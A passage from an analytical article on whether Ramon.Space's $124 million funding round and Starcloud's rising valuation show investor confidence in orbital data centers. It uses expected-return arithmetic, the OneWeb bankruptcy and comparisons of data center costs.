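Those are ambitious numbers, but communications satellites could supply much of the growth without anyone building a data center in orbit. Eutelsat has an option to order more equipment, and the manager of its replacement program described the contract as a step toward the design of IRIS², a constellation planned by the European Union. Ramon.Space has also worked since 2024 with the software company Radisys on mobile phone base stations that run entirely aboard a satellite. The UK Space Agency is helping to fund a new communications processor.

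Four large orders a year is a lot for a company with only one known order of that size, so the investors may be counting on data centers to make up the difference. They wouldn't have to think data centers are likely, because a supplier can earn money from satellites while keeping a stake in a larger market that may never develop.

For example, suppose an investor expects to double its money from onboard computers alone, but to make 20 times its money if orbital data centers become a major industry. If the investor puts the chance of that at 10%, the average return is 3.8 times the investment (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20). The possibility of data centers nearly doubles the expected return, even though the investor thinks that industry is unlikely. An outsider who sees only the investment can't tell whether the investor's estimate was 10% or 60%.

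The investors may still know things that outsiders don't. Before a growth equity firm invests, it normally examines a company's contracts, costs and sales forecasts, and speaks to customers. PSG's decision is therefore fairly good evidence that Ramon.Space has good prospects of selling more onboard computers over the next few years. But investors can't learn from those documents what a Starship launch will cost in 2035 or how often satellites that nobody has built will fail. PSG specializes in software, which gives it no obvious advantage in predicting either, and Micron has reasons to invest besides financial return.

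Experienced investors can misjudge the space industry. OneWeb, whose satellites will carry Ramon.Space's computers, had raised more than $3 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in 2020. New owners completed the constellation, which works and now has customers, but the original investors still lost money. Similarly, even if orbital data centers are built, the first companies to build or supply them may not profit.

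Starcloud's funding is better evidence of confidence in orbital data centers, because the company has no established onboard-computer business to fall back on. Its valuation more than doubled between March and August 2026, from $1.1 billion to $2.3 billion. But Nvidia, one of its new investors, can benefit from selling chips to the company it funds, as Micron can. Venture investors can also accept a high chance of failure if success would pay enough.

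The $124 million is also small compared with the cost of a data center. At van Berkel's figure of $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for about 2 to 3.5 megawatts on Earth, including the chips. By BCG's estimate for orbit, it would pay for about 165 to 190 kilowatts over 20 years. But Ramon.Space is a supplier, so it needs only enough money to develop and make its equipment.

No startup has raised anything close to the cost of a large orbital data center. Starcloud's planned 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion to $1.2 trillion even if built on the ground, and the $450 million it has raised would cover less than 0.1% of that. SpaceX and Google can spend far more, but they are also the most likely to design their own computers. A large equipment order from an orbital data center operator would be much stronger evidence for Ramon.Space's data center business than the funding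 round, but the company has not announced one.
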